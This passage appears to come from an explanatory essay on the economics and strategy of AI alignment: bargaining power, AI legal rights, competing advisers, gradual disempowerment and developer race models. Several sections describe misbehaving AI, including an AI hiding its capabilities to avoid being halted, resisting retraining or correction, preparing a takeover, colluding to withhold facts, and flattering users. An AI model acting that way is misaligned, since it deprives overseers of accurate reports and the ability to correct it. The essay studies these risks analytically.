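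People may not get a deal that leaves them as well off as before, even when one is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, pays only what keeps people working or what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Such a deal was possible in 62 per cent of them, but exchange alone left people better off than before AI in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

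Competition can increase or reduce people's leverage. If several AI systems bid for people's cooperation, they drive the price up to the full value of that cooperation, 1 − *θ*, which still falls to zero once AI can manage without people. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. Ten ports that all want Birch's business have little leverage, even if Birch can't operate without a port, but a coalition of all ten would have much more. Similarly, plans to control AI through chips and data centres give leverage to whoever controls the chips, and other people may get none of the benefit.

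Mohseni mostly treats AI as a single party facing humanity. Alder's shareholders are in a better position because they also have an AI that works for them. Whatever that AI can sell to Birch, or do to Birch if talks fail, adds to their leverage. Mohseni's results apply most directly to people who have no AI they can rely on, so aligned AI becomes more valuable as people's own labour and weapons give them less leverage.

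### How much alignment has to replace leverage

Once AI needs nothing from people and they can't hurt it, they can match their earlier welfare only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this care by a weight *α* between 0 and 1. The AI gives human welfare a weight of *α* and its own goal a weight of 1 − *α*. Let *κ* be its capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with one unit of resources, and let *x*ₕ be the share people need. Leaving them that share means giving up *κx*ₕ of its own goal, and people gain their earlier welfare, *b*. The AI must therefore care at least enough that

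*α* ≥ *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*).

With *x*ₕ at 0.1 and *b* at 0.63, the lower bound is about 0.61 at a capability of 10, 0.94 at 100 and 0.99 at 1,000. An AI that is aligned enough at one level of capability could therefore leave people worse off at a higher one, even if its values don't change. The figures depend on the units used for human welfare and the AI's goal, so the trend matters more than any single number.

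The trend depends on what Mohseni calls the *premise of insatiable goals*. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people get from an extra unit at the share they need. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible fits the premise, because a better factory makes more paperclips from each tonne of steel, but an AI that wants only a million paperclips does not. In Mohseni's calculations, about 42 per cent of combinations required an *α* of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, compared with none when it didn't.

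Economic growth could also weaken the premise. If *x*ₕ falls from a tenth to a thousandth while capability rises from 10 to 1,000, the bound stays at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that *x*ₕ can keep falling, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce these needs only so far.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, is more optimistic about living with unaligned AI. As Mohseni reports his objection, an AI whose goal is bounded would gain hardly anything by harming people, since meeting their material needs takes few resources. Mohseni agrees, as long as consumption is all that people want. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to prevent this. If people give control a weight of *c* and correct the AI with probability *ρ* when they have full control, an AI whose goal is worth at most 1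 may need an *α* of up to

*ρ*/(*ρ* + *c*).

With *c* at 0.5, the bound is 0.5 when the chance of correction is 50 per cent and 0.64 when it is 90 per cent. Better oversight therefore requires a more caring AI, because the AI has more to lose by accepting it. The bound doesn't rise as the AI becomes more capable, so if Barnett is right about bounded goals, people need only a moderately aligned AI, not a nearly perfect one.

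Another reply is that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before AI. But the AI would leave them alone only if it could get everything it wanted without using anything of theirs, which is unlikely if its goals are insatiable.

### Promises that a growing power can't make

If people expect a worse bargain once AI is more capable, they may stop its development while they still can. This can leave both sides worse off than if the AI had promised to keep sharing. But the AI may later be able to escape any promise it makes now.

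Moderate alignment doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, people stopped development at a loss to both sides in 65 per cent of possible futures when *α* was 0, and in 86 per cent when it was 0.8. The more caring AI offered better terms at the start, so people had more to lose by continuing. Such halts still occurred in 43 per cent of futures when *α* was 0.99, and disappeared only above about 0.995.

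An AI that expects people to halt any highly capable system has a reason to hide its ability. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 units to the AI and that tests catch hidden abilities 30 per cent of the time. Hiding is then worth 7 units on average, so the AI gains by hiding if the drawbacks amount to less than that. An aligned AI may also hide its ability if it values continuing, so deliberately failing a test doesn't show that a model is misaligned. Mohseni recommends basing decisions to halt on more than capability alone, and setting up ways to bind AI to future terms while people still have leverage.

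### Legal rights for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI systems as capable as people should be able to use contract law, which already provides a way to make promises binding. Under present law, such systems are property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can predict this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

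Harsher penalties would hardly help, because the AI already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI improves, and it benefits the AI only at human expense.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. No court could enforce an agreement between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would not survive to sue. Courts can, however, enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure. Both sides gain from each bargain, and they would lose the gains from all future bargains if they went to war.

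Suppose trade brings the AI 5 units a year, and it values each year's gains 5 per cent less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 100 units to it, so it won't attack for a one-off gain of 60. If people's contribution shrinks until trade brings only 2 units a year, future trade is worth 40 and the AI gains more by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to trade for longer than many assume. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may leave some work to them, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. Mohseni answers that this *comparative advantage* shows only that people add something, and that to stay as well off as before, they have to add more than the share of resources they need. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Laws that still bound such systems would protect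 people, but enforcement would have to come from another AI that cared about people or from a constraint built into the system itself, so people would again be relying on alignment.

The proposal could also make it easier for Birch to win peacefully. With property rights, Birch's AI could keep its profits in its own name, and peace would give it time to overtake Alder if it grew even slightly faster. Rights to trade reduce the incentive to fight but don't preserve people's share.

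Some experts also fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and courts balance them against each other, so a right to exist needn't rule out shutdown. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should have inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computers they need. It then asks why such an AI would stay loyal rather than quietly prepare a takeover. Inalienable ownership would be hard to reconcile with corrigibility, since people presumably could no longer retrain the AI without its consent.

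### Misaligned advisers in competition

People bargaining with AI systems whose interests oppose theirs may do much better if the systems' interests also oppose one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) shows that a user who consults several differently misaligned AI systems can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned one.

They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each system's goals are that the patient recovers and that the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Say there are three companies, and each system adds 0.3 to its score for its own company's drug. Averaging the three scores gives every drug the same bonus of 0.1, so the resulting ranking is the same as the doctor's.

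The general condition is that some weighted average of the systems' preferences comes close to the user's. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. If *U*ᵢ is how much system *i* values an outcome and *u* is how much the user values it, there must be weights *w*ᵢ that are never negative and add up to one, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

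for every outcome. The user doesn't need to know the weights. If one of the three drug companies has no system in the market, the best average favours the other two drugs by 0.15, and *ε* is 0.075.

The proofs concern *Nash equilibria*, situations in which no system can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the doctor is getting poor advice in such an equilibrium. Any one of the systems could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned system would give, and none of them gains by doing so. The weighted average of their interests therefore doesn't gain either. But that average is almost the same as the doctor's interest, so the doctor can't be missing much. Collina and colleagues proved three versions of this result:

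- If an aligned system could teach the user which action is best, the user gets within 2*ε* of what that system would provide.
- If an aligned system could teach the user only roughly how good each action is, the user still does nearly as well under a further condition on how the user's information overlaps with the systems'. The user must report their beliefs honestly and choose better actions more often but not always. The possible loss is then somewhat larger than 2*ε*.
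- If the user tests all the systems and then relies only on the best one, the loss is at most 2*ε* without any further assumption about what an aligned system could teach.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. One set of instructions stood for the user, and 100 reworded versions stood for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of the systems' judgements had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single system. With film ratings by real people, the reduction was over 70 per cent. A simple average did poorly, so the result depends on some particular weighting being close to the user's judgements. An average of nine models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than the best single model did.

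They then calculated the equilibria of some small games with up to six systems. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees and often did better. In most cases, much of the improvement came from adding a second system. This is encouraging for Alder's shareholders, who could ask several rival systems about a port instead of having to find one they could trust completely.

The guarantee is weaker if the systems share a bias. If all three drug companies' systems rank expensive treatment above no treatment, so does every weighted average of them. Reworded instructions produce varied errors almost by design, but real systems trained on similar data may make the same errors. If every available system were biased toward giving AI more power, adding more systems wouldn't help.

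Collusion is a separate problem, because a Nash equilibrium ensures only that no system can gain by changing its strategy alone. Several systems could still agree to withhold the same fact. Collina and colleagues also assume that each system commits to its way of answering before the user chooses, as a model with fixed weights does. An agent that remembers past conversations and adapts to them may not fit this assumption.

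Most importantly for the contest with Birch, the systems in these theorems can influence the world only through the user's decisions, whereas Birch's AI can buy a port without approval from Alder's shareholders.

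## When every AI is aligned and people still lose influence

Suppose there were no Birch, and every freight company, bank and ministry had an AI that served its owners as well as Alder's does. Competition between these organisations might still push them all in a direction none of their owners would choose. Carlsmith thinks this possibility is why some people remain afraid even when they imagine that alignment has been solved.

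### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which such competition ends in human extinction:

1. Several companies sell software that can run other companies. Managers use it to automate most of their own work.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
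3. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. One of these firms develops AI engineers, which improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
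5. Goods become very cheap. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. It is hard to bring a legal case, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and prices are very low.
7. People realise that the firms are damaging their long-term prospects, but they now depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down.
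8. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

The order of events hardly changes the outcome. In another version, firms automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

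Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. Similarly, shutting down or aligning one company might hardly affect the production web, because its competitors would take over its role.

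Competition keeps the process going because people produce slowly, and slow producers lose business to fast ones. Critch suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, and reducing competitive pressure through arrangements that make cooperation easier. One admiring reader thought the story overestimated this pressure, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against companies that automate everything.

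### What Critch and Christiano disagree about

Christiano objected in the comments that the AI systems in this story are misaligned. An aligned firm would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that competition determines how firms produce, not what their owners do with the proceeds. Alder's shareholders could still spend their dividends on farmland and clean water. If oxygen were running out, an AI that worked for people would try as hard to secure it as other machines tried to secure electricity. It would also tell the board where things were heading.

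Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the members correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop, but none manages to negotiate an end to the practice.

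Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks small imperfections matter when an AI makes many decisions. If each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of matching the owners' wishes, the chance that 10,000 independent decisions all match is about 37 per cent. For a million decisions, it is practically zero. These errors are dangerous only if they add up. Christiano expects a well-designed AI to help correct its own errors, but Critch doubts this would work for an AI that starts very far from perfect alignment.

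Christiano answered that Critch's AI chief executive was plainly misaligned. In his view, an AI that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

Both accept that competition makes firms automate, produce and reinvest. They disagree about whether owners must keep checking an AI for it to go on serving them. If they must, control takes time, and competition will erode it. If Alder's AI would serve its shareholders equally well without the meetings, they lose nothing by cancelling them. Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much work the checks involve. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and competition causes most of the harm. If they take a large fraction of the effort it took to train the AI, it was badly misaligned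 to begin with.

Even perfectly aligned systems can leave their owners worse off if the owners can't reach an agreement. Suppose ten freight companies share a bay, and each can earn an extra $10 million a year by burning dirty fuel. Each company that does so causes $2 million of damage to the owners of each of the ten companies, including its own. A company gains $8 million by polluting, whatever the others do. But if all ten pollute, each gains $10 million and suffers $20 million of damage. An honest AI would tell its owners that they will lose money by stopping alone, and that all ten would gain by stopping together.

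Christiano accepts that alignment doesn't automatically make an AI good at bargaining. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments could reach an agreement if the alternative were extinction. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up over 40 per cent of the world economy. Aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die, and these few governments could force everyone else to slow down. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought it unlikely. Small firms might also catch up with the great powers before anyone stopped them.

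Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would cause extinction this century, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

### Institutions with aims of their own

One of Christiano's eleven reasons strategy-stealing could fail is that organisations are easier to build around targets people can check, such as profit, than around ones they can't, such as the wise use of wealth. If organisations with measurable targets outgrow the others, more of the economy will pursue those targets, whether or not anyone values them for their own sake.

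A commenter on Critch's post noted that even raising a company's share value doesn't necessarily benefit its shareholders. For example, if Alder's shareholders live beside a port, an AI that raises the share price in a way that fills their air with diesel fumes may leave them worse off.

Christiano thinks this pressure is real but weak, since someone who values production only as a means can invest as much as someone who values it for itself. Someone who saves less falls behind, but slowly. In his example, the average person saves 99 per cent of their income and one person saves 95 per cent. He estimated that the second person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is smaller, about 31 per cent. Taxes typically transfer much more than that from savers to spenders.

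Critch replied that advantages too small to alarm a regulator can still add up. Suppose one country tolerates a ruthless business culture because it is productive, and a rival copies it to keep up. Both end up with powerful firms whose leaders don't care about preserving human life. Christiano asked why ruthless firms would be more productive than firms that cared about people and reinvested just as much. He also doubted that ruthless firms would help one another across borders, since an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose business. Critch suggested that monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained, but firms that cared about people could do the same.

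Christiano has the better argument about values, but he assumes that alignment takes few resources. If alignment slows growth noticeably, people could still lose most of their influence over the future.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from companies to all of society. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms paid wages because they needed workers, and governments that relied on their citizens' labour had a reason to represent them. Ideas spread through human minds, so a culture that left its members unable to work or survive tended to die out.

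AI could remove this need in all three areas. People would still have formal means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but these could weaken too. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could use AI to influence their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise against it. Mohseni's bargaining model describes a similar loss of leverage, but here people aren't bargaining with a single AI.

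Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough to keep people from losing influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that loss. They think the loss could end in human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose control. This assumption is questionable because progress depends on investment, electricity and chips, and a society in serious trouble might stop supplying them. An interruption could give people time to recover, but only if it came before they had lost the means to do so.

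### Whether owners would become figureheads

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson disputed the argument for gradual disempowerment. He thought its most convincing versions either involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

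Davidson argued that people would lose their wages, but those who owned capital would keep it, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push their pay down to the price of the computing they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. Kulveit replied that it is hard to keep a share of an economy during radical technological change, and that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Davidson answered that owners already depend on the state.

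A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That gives people without wages good reason to fear their government, but it doesn't explain how the people in charge of the government would lose power.

Kulveit argues that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. The legal owners of an AI-run economy might become figureheads in the same way. A commenter objected that the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they knew this.

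Davidson also expected people with money to decide which cultural products succeed. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want to buy. He said the owners of anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan, for example, have very little money but can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Ownership might not help much, though, if every owner told their AI to produce whatever attracted the most attention.

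Davidson and Kulveit disagree most sharply about leaders. Davidson thinks only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, he argues, they should notice that they are losing power and agree to stop. Kulveit thinks such leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. If a government's AI is loyal to the institution, officials may come to approve whatever the AI proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist that.

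One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might accept a bargain such as "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which their AI could do anything. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't hand over to an AI that represented their interests instead. The co-author mainly answered that such an AI might perform much worse, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to build it. The argument therefore depends again on the size of the alignment tax. If the tax is low, leaders can use an AI that represents their interests and keep their power without falling behind.

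Davidson also doubted that partial alignment would last. The distinctive danger comes from AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to look after people. Millions of such systems could work on alignment for years at more than a hundred times human speed, and might solve it before people lost much. Because people would lose influence gradually, they could also respond as it happened. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, since governments have not done enough despite detailed scientific warnings. Shulman expected leaders facing their own imminent deaths to behave more as they have towards nuclear war, which they have so far avoided.

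### Signs so far

Kulveit's co-author thinks the process has already begun, because companies and states are racing to build AI that isn't fully aligned. The race is evidence that competition can override caution, but it is weaker evidence for the distinctive part of the argument, that institutions neglect people once they no longer need them. Institutions still need people for most things, and even Google DeepMind needs them for most of its code changes.

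*Rentier states*, whose governments are funded by oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work, are a closer comparison. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what can happen when rulers don't depend on their people. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so people who already have strong institutions may be able to keep them. Keeping them would be harder in an AI economy, because AI could also replace the teachers, soldiers and civil servants that Norway's government still needs.

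### A warning the user may not want

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper that people with aligned AI would ask it for advice. If it told them that a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, they would choose another. They wouldn't have to coordinate, since each powerful person has a selfish reason to stay powerful. Kulveit asked whose AI would give the advice. An AI under government control might confirm that a citizen was losing influence and then refuse to help them reform the government.

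People may also not want AI to tell them the truth. Davidson tried to make the best case against his own position by imagining customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. In this scenario, companies stop selling more truthful systems because those systems make the companies look bad, until even their own employees have no honest AI to consult. A few people who still want the truth can use strategy-stealing to keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share may be less than 1 per cent, and they would lose any vote on what to do with the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

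Some evidence weighs against this hope. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models are misaligned in ways that appear on hard-to-check tasks. It attributes this mainly to developers' grading of such tasks in training, which can reward work that only looks successful. A warning about harm twenty years away is very hard to check. Training on users' ratings, which tend to favour disempowering conversations, could also make unwelcome warnings rarer.

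Steven Byrnes called the underlying difficulty a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't make unwise people wise. If a user doesn't want to think about a problem, an AI could respect that wish or override it for the user's own good. Overriding it could prevent a disaster, but the AI would then be deciding which of the user's wishes count. Christiano's broad notion of corrigibility avoids part of this conflict because it requires the AI to keep people informed and leave the decision to them.

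An AI designed to empower Alder's shareholders should therefore warn them about a collective harm they are profiting from, even if they haven't asked. In the example of the bay, it would have to mention the damage while the company was still earning an extra $10 million a year from dirty fuel. Developers could test for this in a simulated market, and repeat the test with owners who have made clear they don't want bad news.

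Whether the AI passes depends partly on what it measures. If it counts each year's outcomes for 10 per cent less than the previous year's, a loss of $100 million in thirty years counts about as much as a loss of $4.2 million today. The AI would then accept the damage for an immediate gain of $5 million, and might not warn anyone. If all the damage fell on nearby towns, an AI that considered only the shareholders' empowerment would miss it.

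A warning also has to reach enough people who will act on it. If five of the ten companies stop polluting, the other five each earn $10 million from dirty fuel and suffer $10 million of damage, so they break even. The five that stopped suffer the same damage without the earnings, so they are no better off than when all ten were polluting.

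## Races between developers and agreements to limit them

AI developers face much the same problem as the ten companies in the bay. A developer that delays a model to align it bears all of the lost business but shares the benefit of lower risk with everyone else. Suppose three developers are worth $1 trillion each and would lose everything in a catastrophe. If one of them delayed its next model, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by 5 percentage points, but the developer would lose $80 billion in business. Its own expected benefit is only $50 billion, so it releases the model on time. Yet the delay would have been worth $150 billion to the three companies together, and far more to the rest of the world. A developer can therefore decline to align its AI even when it knows how and can afford to.

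The rewards for speed are also large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which would be hard to justify if their models fell behind.

### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this incentive in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which later race models build on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Team *i* has a capability *c*ᵢ and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score,

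*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ,

wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, so *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, and can then expect about *s* − *Δ*. By staying behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader picks the highest level at which overtaking doesn't pay, which is

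*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

or 1 if *Δ* is greater than *e*.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the losers get nothing (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the losers still get 0.6, the leader chooses 0.5. This is the reasoning behind a windfall clause, in which developers promise to share extremely large profits, giving the losers a stake in the winner's success. A lower alignment tax also leads the leader to choose more safety. If each unit of safety took only half a unit off a team's score, the leader in the first case would choose 0.4 instead of 0.2.

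A narrow lead is more likely when more teams compete. If every team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1, the average risk of disaster with *n* teams is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that teams tend to take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

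### When competition makes the outcome less safe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

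In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. For example, suppose that whoever builds AGI has a 75 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion and a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $4 trillion. The winner can expect to lose $250 billion, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But a firm that lets a rival build AGI can expect to lose $1 trillion, so it would still rather win.

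According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competition could explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. They may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because such rules would let them slow down without losing to a rival.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. A tax on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about voluntary restraint, since a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too.

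The economist Li Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one firm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. A lab in a race will accept another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative danger by at least

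*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint profit, the threshold is *r*. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3 per cent a month when each lab decides for itself and 0.25 per cent under the common rule.

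| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That fall is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the lab makes a very small cut, its rivals hardly respond.

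The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan then chose *κ* to make three labs spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model assumes a fast race and isn't evidence of one. The last row of the table also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, even though hardly any of it goes into capability research.

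### Taking computing power from customers

A companion paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), asks who should give up the computing power that safety research needs. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At any moment, the danger is

(*h* + *kv*)e^(−*S*).

In this formula, *h* is the monthly danger of having a model as capable as the current one, *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable model, and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. If *H* is the total danger over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

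The lab starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. A regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, equal to about two months of average service. At a constant rate, this would raise the safety share to 14.8 per cent and lower the customers' share to 35.2 per cent. Safety researchers would then learn roughly 36 per cent faster.

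Spending more of this budget early is better, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows and customers lose less while models are still weak. With this timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If it starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. The best rule Gan tested that could also cut capability research reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

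This is encouraging for date-competitiveness, since the lab still reaches each level of capability on schedule. Part of the alignment tax falls on its customers, who receive less service. However, the results depend on the following inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Risk at full speed | 75%, or 25% in the milder case | AI Futures Project's judgement; Gan's choice of a lower case |
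| Risk after a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the milder case | AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy, which Gan applied to a pause |
| Starting shares of computing power | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, but similar to recent growth in Anthropic's spending |
| Research speed at the end of takeoff | Ten times the starting speed | Assumed |
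| Services customers can lose | 11.5% | Chosen by Gan |

The pause figure is especially important because Gan uses it to calculate how much safety research reduces danger. If safety research is less productive than the AI Futures Project's judgement implies, taking computing power from customers will achieve less. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which may be difficult.

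The allocation model has only one lab and represents its rivals with a deadline. A real lab that gave its customers a fifth less computing power might lose them to a competitor. In Gan's race model, when all three labs have to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. That model leaves out revenue from customers, so it probably exaggerates how much labs would put into capability research, but a safety minimum could still work poorly without a limit on speed.

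Gan finds that funding safety by slowing capability research becomes cheaper than drawing on customers if research takes up more than about 64 per cent of computing power. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that is research, the cheaper option for Anthropic would be to slow capability research, which would also delay its next models.

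### What developers promised in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its safety measures, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited this decision. Gan's model helps explain why a company in a race would make such a change, since a lab that slows down alone bears the commercial loss and achieves much less than a common rule would. But in the same model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points.

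On 29 September, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check these controls, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to reduce risk only by improving safety work.

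In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, based partly on *perplexity* (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

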